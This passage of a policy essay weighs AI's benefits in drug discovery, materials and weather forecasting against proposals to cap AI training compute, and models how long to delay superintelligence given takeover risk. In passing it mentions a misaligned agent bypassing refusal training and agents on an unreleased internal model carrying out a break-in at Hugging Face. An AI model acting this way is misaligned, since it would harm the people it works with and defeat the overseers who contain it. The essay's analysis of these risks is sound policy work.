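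**Drugs designed with AI.** Drug companies also use AI to choose the protein that a drug should act on and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine used it for both steps in developing rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on a placebo. This is encouraging for a disease that steadily gets worse, but the groups were small and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

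Other drug candidates have had mixed results. In May 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early hints that it worked. In December 2025, Takeda reported success in two large trials of a psoriasis pill, zasocitinib. Its discoverers had combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. By the end of that year, no regulator had approved a drug whose molecule was undisputedly designed by AI.

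Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted trial results through 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, which is consistent with the usual rate given so few molecules. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but no better than people at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

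The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's US trade association, calculated in 2021 that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 trials were eventually approved, and that those drugs took 10.5 years on average to get from the start of phase 1 to approval. Success rates were roughly 52% in phase 1, 29% in phase 2, 58% in phase 3 and 91% at regulatory review. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to the 87.5% that Jayatunga and colleagues found and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise to about 13%. Companies would get two-thirds more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but each would still take about as long.

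Much of that time is hard to cut. Hospitals have to recruit patients, and doctors have to wait for a disease to run its course before they can tell whether a drug has slowed it. A side effect that affects one person in 5,000 will probably go unnoticed in a trial of 500. A standard review by the US regulator takes about ten months, so even instant approval would remove only a small part of the decade. AI could save more time by helping companies abandon bad drug candidates early and choose patients who are likely to respond.

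### Materials

New materials could lead to better batteries, solar cells and superconductors. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. To find stable crystals, GNoME proposes variations on known ones and uses a neural network to estimate their energy. A slower physics calculation then checks the promising candidates, and GNoME uses the results to train the network further.

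*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that about 380,000 of the structures it predicted using deep learning were stable enough to be good candidates, compared with about 48,000 known before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Nobody had shown that the rest could be made or would be useful.

Automated laboratories are designed to make new materials. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and heat powders and take X-ray measurements of the product, and software interprets the measurements and adjusts the recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

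Chemists soon disputed this. *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic materials prediction and autonomous synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The computer had predicted crystals in which every element has its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two similar elements often share positions at random, and about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials of this kind. The A-Lab's scientists replied that they had wanted to show what a laboratory could do without people, and that a person could analyse the products more carefully.

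Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in a commentary in *Chemistry of Materials*, made a similar criticism of GNoME. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of GNoME's compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use, and others were minor variations on known compounds.

The same problem arose in 2025 with Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals with specified properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues used it to generate a material with a target resistance to compression, and the sample their partners made came within 20% of that target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound matched one described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. MatterGen had still found a material with roughly the right property, which could be useful,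 but the material was not new.

In May 2025, MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that for a few months had seemed to be strong evidence that AI speeds up materials research in industry, and asked for its withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student in economics, claimed that a large US company had given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams among its 1,018 materials scientists, and that the scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor both praised the paper. In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew the field asked them how the tool worked and which laboratory could have seen such gains, and they took the matter to the university.

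Without that paper, the case for AI in materials rests mainly on faster predictions, which are valuable if they help chemists decide what to try next. DeepMind said in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. Such laboratories will be better judged by how many of their materials people end up using.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting offers the clearest comparison because forecasts can be checked within days. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use a supercomputer to solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. Since small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, weather services run the model many times from slightly different starting points. This set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows how likely each outcome is.

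Machine-learned models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over a few hours, instead of solving equations. Google DeepMind's GenCast starts with random noise and refines it, step by step, into a plausible version of the world's weather 12 hours ahead. It repeats this process 30 times to make a 15-day forecast, and it builds an ensemble by making several forecasts from different noise.

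Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained GenCast, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They compared it with the ensemble forecast they regarded as the world's best, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast did better on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead, and each forecast took about eight minutes on one specialised chip.

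Weather services now use such models routinely. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its physics-based model. An AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one, according to ECMWF (2025). ECMWF added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI system's errors were typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physics-based model's for forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the improvement amounted to between half a day and a day of extra warning.

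Tropical cyclones are a harder test for AI forecasting. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that a successor to GenCast predicts their paths, strength and wind patterns about as accurately three days ahead as earlier models did two days ahead. DeepMind likens this one-day gain to a decade of normal progress. It trained the model on global weather and records of nearly 5,000 storms, and the model now produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

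The US National Hurricane Center's own check of the 2025 season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), found that DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths up to three days ahead, and beat those for the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. It predicted the strength of Atlantic storms about as well as the official forecasts did, but specialised physics-based hurricane models did better at longer range in the Pacific. The centre's forecasters were still better than the computer models at predicting when an Atlantic storm would suddenly strengthen. By early September 2026, DeepMind was again ahead of the official forecasts of storm paths, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

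These comparisons measure accuracy rather than lives saved. DeepMind says its model helped the centre forecast Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica in October 2025, giving people more time to prepare. That is probably true, but it is hard to tell how many people would have died with the older forecast.

Google's newest model, WeatherNext 3, takes in live satellite images and makes a new forecast every hour, with detail down to 5 kilometres for some variables. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports improvements of up to 60% in rain forecasts. That figure is based on a satellite dataset that Google also used to train the model. Measured against rain gauges on the ground, the improvement was 10%.

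The main doubt about AI weather models is whether they can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some place on land broke the local record for that month. They counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, treating each grid square and time separately. Three leading AI models were mostly more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based model in ordinary weather, but less accurate on the records at nearly every lead time. The larger the margin by which the weather broke the old record, the more the AI models underestimated how extreme it was.

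Wessel, Spuler and colleagues think this comparison was unfair (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026). The AI models it tested produce a single forecast and are trained to keep it close to the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has an equal chance of reaching 34°C or 40°C, such a model will forecast about 37°C and miss a record that is quite likely. A single run of a physics-based model will forecast one of the two temperatures.

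Wessel and colleagues compared AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the predecessor of Google's latest model, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to a similar level, but it still did worse than the AI models on other measures of predicting extremes.

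Wessel and colleagues have largely answered the objection for heat, but their results don't cover record wind or rain. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models were mostly better at predicting temperature extremes and cyclone paths, while physics-based models were mostly better at predicting the peak strength of storms. Almost all the tests on record-breaking weather had used single-forecast models. A local record is also less of a problem if similar weather has occurred elsewhere. In 2024 two AI models predicted, up to eight days ahead, rainfall in Dubai about twice as heavy as any in the region's training data, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in other places.

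AI weather forecasting still depends on physics-based systems. AIFS takes its starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that an upgrade to that system increased the errors in AIFS's temperature forecasts by up to 20% until engineers retrained AIFS. Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in systems that combine the two methods, for example by using machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast.

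### Could AI cure most major diseases in ten years?

None of these results comes close to the cures that Amodei expects within five to ten years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is better than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries that make many others possible, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent limits the pace. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biologists could achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise take 50 to 100.

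Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time. But he thinks trials are slow partly because most drugs work only a little, so detecting their benefit takes many patients and several years. The benefit of a very effective drug would be clear sooner. The Covid-19 vaccines went from a published virus genome to authorisation in less than a year.

The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because so many people were catching Covid-19 that a trial with more than 40,000 participants could compare infections after a few months. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so even an excellent drug to prevent it would need a long trial. At the historical average of 10.5 years, a drug that entered its first trial today would reach patients in 2037, after Amodei's ten years end in 2036.

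The history of drug research is also discouraging. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, chemists began making and testing molecules far faster, and the cost of reading genes fell sharply. Amodei could reply that those tools sped up single steps, whereas his AI would decide which steps to take. That reply is fair if medicine is held back by a lack of good ideas, but weaker if it lacks knowledge of the human body that only slow experiments on people can supply.

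A disease can persist long after a cure is discovered. For about a decade, doctors have been able to cure more than 95% of hepatitis C patients with a course of pills. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people still had the disease in 2022 and that about 240,000 died of it that year, mostly because they had never received a diagnosis or treatment.

Rentosertib is a small example of both sides of the argument. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to settling on a molecule, a stage that often takes several years. But people first took the drug in 2021, and almost four years later the published evidence that it works came from a 12-week trial of 71 patients. If AI is starting to change medicine as Amodei expects, an early sign should be a higher success rate in phase 2, where most drugs fail because they do not help patients enough.

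## Which benefits would survive a limit on the most capable AI?

The cures Amodei hopes for depend on AI more capable than any that exists, but specialised systems already improve storm forecasts and speed up the reading of mammograms. Many people who want to limit the most capable AI therefore argue that the world could keep most of the benefits and give up only the dangerous part.

### The case for tools

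In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human control. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability in one system. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but can only bid, and AlphaGo is superhuman only at Go. Aguirre would allow both. He would be much more cautious about systems that combine two of the properties, and would not build any that fully combine all three.

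Aguirre wants to give scientists powerful tools instead of building artificial scientists. He says "we may lose surprisingly little" this way, but accepts that curing all diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback.

His Tool AI includes both narrow AI and capable general systems that answer questions but do not act. These general systems may be hard to keep separate from agents, because an agent is largely a general model connected to software that lets it act, and a user can add that software later.

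The MIRI draft relies mainly on compute thresholds instead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues also included exemptions for narrow AI. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general abilities. The treaty's technical body could exempt whole activities, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even from the ban on the largest runs.

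### Where real models fall

Developers often publish how many chips they used and for how long, but not the total FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, explains how to estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, how long they ran, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed it achieves in practice, usually 30% to 50%.

GenCast, the Google DeepMind weather model, is a good example. *U-Cast* (2026), a paper on a cheaper forecasting model, reports that GenCast trained for five days on 32 of Google's TPU v5 chips, or 160 chip-days. The faster version of that chip can do 4.59 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the total is:

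160 × 86,400 × 4.59 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is a quarter of the amount at which monitoring starts. Even at full speed the run would have stayed below the line.

Its successor, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, is harder to classify. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports 490 chip-days for each of its four component models. Each was trained on a mix of two kinds of chip and took between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, depending on the mix. A treaty would have to specify whether the four count as one run. If they do, FGN would clearly need approval. Either way, Google would have to train it in a monitored facility, because training used about 160 chips at once and the draft allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside such facilities. Sixteen H100-equivalents is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

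Other weather models fall on both sides of the monitoring threshold. *GraphCast* (2022) reports training an earlier DeepMind model for four weeks on 32 chips, or close to 10²² FLOP. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that the largest version of NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with a physics-based model, trained for three weeks on 256 chips. That is roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need monitoring. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a model that makes 51 forecasts at a time and was trained on two chips.

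DeepMind trained its protein model AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, using about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, are far larger. One of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained on 768 chips for over five months and used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

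The largest version of ESM3, a model that can design new proteins, took slightly more computation to train than the ban allows. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP but attributes this figure to the smallest version, which must be a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) times the number of pieces of training data. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion pieces of data, that gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The published figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

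| Model | Built for | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Weather | about 2.5 × 10²¹ | Free |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | about 3 × 10²¹ | Free |
| ESM3, smallest version | Protein design | below 10²² | Free |
| FGN | Weather | about 10²² for each of four models | Free or monitored |
| NeuralGCM, largest version | Weather and climate | about 5 × 10²² | Monitored |
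| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein design | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| GPT-4 | General use | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Banned |
| Grok 4 | General use | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned |

In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the newest models may have had larger ones.

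These figures support Aguirre on weather forecasting and protein structures. ESM3's developers could also have met the limit by training about 7% less, which would hardly have changed the model. Later versions would be harder to keep under the limit, because compute for the largest protein language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Weather models could eventually reach the limit too. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models and found that training on ten times as much data reduced error by up to 3.2-fold in the model that gained most.

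In 2025, Epoch AI found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, none of them in biology. A limit that high would have spared every known biology model, but it would also have allowed new general models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues want a lower limit because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year.

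### What an exemption would have to say

If the limit stays low, large biology models will need an exemption, and it will be hard to write one that doesn't also cover general models. An American rule from 2023, since revoked, illustrates the difficulty. It required companies to report on models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" above 10²³ FLOP, but on other models only above 10²⁶. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still avoid the stricter threshold, because most of its data would be ordinary text.

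The MIRI draft would give developers the opposite incentive, to make a general model look like a biology model. Requiring most of the data to be biological would not prevent this. If 10% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run were spent on general text and computer code, that alone would use 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the draft allows for an entire model. The exemption would therefore have to limit the total compute spent on general material, not its share. A ban on all words would exclude ESM3, whose training data include keywords that describe what proteins do.

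Inspectors would also need to test the finished model for general abilities, and the exemption would have to forbid anyone from building the model into a more general one. The draft already gives the technical body access to the code and data of monitored runs. But American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run, and a drug company might not want either group to see its unpublished results.

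A limit could also delay the use of new methods. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so a laboratory that invented a better way to model proteins might have to wait before using it at scale. Narrow AI borrows heavily from general AI. Most large protein models now use the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which came from research on machine translation. If governments restricted research that makes general models more capable or cheaper to train, biologists would lose some of these ideas.

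### What general models did in 2026

The strongest evidence against relying on narrow tools comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

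In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

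General models also produced a practical result in cryptography. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it.

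Specialised systems might have found some of these results eventually. DeepMind's AlphaProof, built to write mathematical proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But even AlphaProof needed a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, to translate ordinary mathematical statements into formal ones for training.

Biologists have used general models as well. In 2025 FutureHouse, a US non-profit laboratory, described Robin, a group of agents running on general language models. Robin read the research on a common cause of blindness, proposed experiments and analysed the results. It suggested treating the disease with ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma in Japan. People did the laboratory work, and the evidence came from cells rather than patients. Still, Robin helped decide what to try, which is the step that Amodei thinks holds biology back.

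Software may be the benefit that depends most on general models, because a programmer has to understand what the program is for. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI agents to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the released versions, a job that had taken teams of volunteers years (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 2026).

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. If governments had adopted it at once, the world would probably have missed most of the year's mathematics and the attack on HAWK. It would probably also have avoided the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on a new internal model. Nobody could have listed these gains or harms in advance, so any estimate of what the world would lose from a halt is likely to leave out some of the most important items.

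### How much could frozen models still deliver?

If a halt began now but let people keep using existing models, the models behind the 2026 results would remain available. Its drafters would have to specify whether people could also keep using unreleased models, since an internal Claude model found the central idea in Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Existing models could keep producing gains for years if organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, reports that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations opened to get half their mechanical power from electric motors. The largest gains came after owners redesigned their factories around the motors. Medicine can also be slow to adopt new methods, and hospitals that act on the MASAI trial of breast screening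 will be adopting one that is already five years old.

Companies could double AI's contribution in Acemoglu's formula by using it for twice as many of the suitable tasks, even if the models never improved. But factories kept getting better motors while they reorganised, and some organisations may be waiting for more reliable AI. If a hospital will not use a system that makes one serious mistake in 100 cases, it will not adopt that system later unless someone reduces the error rate.

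Developers could do some of this without making the underlying model more capable, for example by connecting it to a hospital's records or having a second copy check its answers. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting, which does not change the model's weights. But according to the draft's notes, the research ban would cover better algorithms for running models, so it is unclear how far developers could go.

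They could also retrain existing models within limits. The draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP for this, enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 170 billion tokens of new text. A hospital could easily keep a model up to date with medical guidelines, and weather services could retrain their forecasting models when their data changed. The draft would ban larger adaptations, including the two that *Thomson* (2026) describes for "sovereign AI", systems that a country or organisation controls itself. The paper puts the compute at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 4.6 × 10²³ for the larger.

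Cost also affects how widely people can use frozen models. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. Part of that fall comes from better chips and algorithms. The draft would restrict research on both, so the price would probably fall more slowly, even though factories could keep making existing chips.

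The plan to keep existing models in use also assumes that they are safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues based their proposal on the models of 2025, which they did not think could do much to advance superintelligence on their own. They warned that if developers trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. METR estimated that AI was already causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026. A halt that began now might therefore have to restrict what people could do with the best existing models, which would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than the proposal suggests.

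### Skills that serve both purposes

Even if general models were limited, the remaining tools could still do harm. According to Epoch AI, some biology models predict how easily a virus will spread or whether it will resist drugs. Both vaccine makers and people designing weapons need these predictions. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology models had any safeguards against misuse, though the most capable ones tended to have more safeguards.

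A protein model that cannot plan or act will not take control by itself, but a general agent could use it to help do so. A treaty that exempts biology models would therefore need safety rules for them, even if its only aim were to prevent a takeover.

In computer security, defenders look for flaws to repair, and attackers look for the same flaws to exploit. The attack on HAWK was useful because Anthropic published it before anyone relied on the scheme. A halt might help defenders by leaving both sides with their current abilities. Defenders could use existing models to find and repair the flaws those models can detect, without a stronger model exposing more every few months. But people would keep writing software with new flaws, and many organisations are slow to install repairs.

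Programming is perhaps the hardest skill to separate into beneficial and dangerous uses. An agent that can build and test a large program for a bank can do much of the same work for an AI laboratory. Developers could train it to refuse certain requests, but it would still have the skill, and a misaligned agent or someone who stole the model might bypass the restriction.

The table below shows how the draft's limits would affect the main benefits if people could still use existing models. "Delayed" means the benefit would have to wait until governments lifted or relaxed the limits. Someone who died before a delayed treatment arrived would never benefit from it.

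| Benefit | Under a halt | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Better weather forecasts | Kept | Most models are small; larger ones need approval |
| AI-supported breast screening | Kept | Hospitals adopting existing systems |
| Predicting protein structures | Kept | Current models fall below the ban |
| Designing proteins with much larger models | Delayed | Kept if an exemption covers them |
| Help with office work and programming | Kept at today's level | Continued use of existing models |
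| Finding flaws in software and cryptography | Partly kept | Existing models can continue, and so can attackers |
| Solving open problems in mathematics | Partly kept | Problems beyond today's models would wait |
| Cures that need an artificial scientist | Delayed | Narrow tools might supply some of them |
| Very fast growth from automating nearly all work | Delayed | It needs the general AI that a halt would prevent |
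| Treatment for people who die before a delayed cure arrives | Lost | The length of the halt, and whether the cure would have come |

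## How much delay is worth its cost?

If slowing AI down delayed a cure, some people would die waiting for it, but an AI takeover could kill everyone. Because lives are at stake either way, a short calculation can show how much a year of delay must reduce the risk of takeover to be worthwhile.

### Counting only people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a takeover would kill everyone, and future generations don't count. If developers launch superintelligence now, with a chance p of takeover, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − p. If they wait a year and the chance falls to q, the share is (1 − 0.0075) × (1 − q). Waiting saves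 more people when:

p − q > 0.0075 × (1 − q)

For fairly small risks, this means a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of takeover by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For example, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut it only to 9.5%.

The same arithmetic limits how long anyone should wait, since a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, should accept a delay of at most six or seven years, and that long only if waiting would remove the risk completely. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the limit is about six months.

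If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would be half as high. It would fall much further if AI cured diseases without stopping ageing. For example, if the people it saved lived another ten years on average, and a takeover shortened the average life by 40 years, the threshold would be about 0.09 points. Much of the case for hurrying therefore depends on AI making lives very long, which goes well beyond the cures that Amodei forecasts.

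Each further year of delay will probably reduce the risk by less than the year before. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the first year lowers it by 2 percentage points and the eleventh by just under 0.7. The best delay is then ten years, which leaves a 7% risk. If research halved the risk each year, the best delay would be four years. If it removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, even one year of delay would not be worthwhile.

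The threshold also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, and an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance. On selfish grounds, the older person should want a year's delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 5 percentage points. Many grandparents would accept a smaller reduction for their grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom points out that young people also want their parents to live.

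### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40 for any risk x below that level. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

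That calculation compares launching now with never launching. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that the initial risk p₀ shrinks at a steady rate r as safety research advances. With a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, the best time to launch is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results for many cases, including these:

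| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the initial risk is high and safety progress is neither fast nor very slow. With fast progress, a long delay is unnecessary. With very slow progress, it reduces risk too little to justify postponing the benefits.

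However, the model overstates how many people will die soon. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom sets the death rate at a constant 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is over three times the rate implied by his figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a death rate of 0.75% changes the formula's delay from 8 months to 11 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but even at 1% the delay is almost nine years.

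The results also depend on how people value the future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. The best strategy in these models is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that developers can safely contain a very capable system while they study it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that assumption. Most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pause before release would not have stopped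 them.

The sharpest objections concern what the model leaves out. In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people want more than extra years for themselves; they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think only people now alive matter, but that it is worth working out what would follow if that were true. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls speeding up AI in present circumstances "abhorrent", although at 58 he has more reason than most to hurry under the model.

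### If future generations count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that an advanced civilisation could spread through the reachable universe and support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay loses many of them. But the universe's resources will last for billions of years. A year's delay therefore wastes perhaps a billionth of what the future could hold, while extinction wastes all of it. By this reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

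Less extreme views also lower the threshold. If all future people together count as much as everyone now alive, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.37 points. If they count nine times as much, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.07 points.

Delay still has a downside for people who care mainly about the distant future, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that superintelligence would protect against such disasters. Waiting is then worthwhile only while each year of delay cuts the risk from AI by more than the chance of another catastrophe that year. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the threshold is about 0.1 percentage points, far above Bostrom's threshold of a billionth. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent from AI.

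Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument from future generations would justify reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments use to decide on road safety, is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

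### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, carried out an analysis of this kind. He supposed that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as:

v ≤ g/δ

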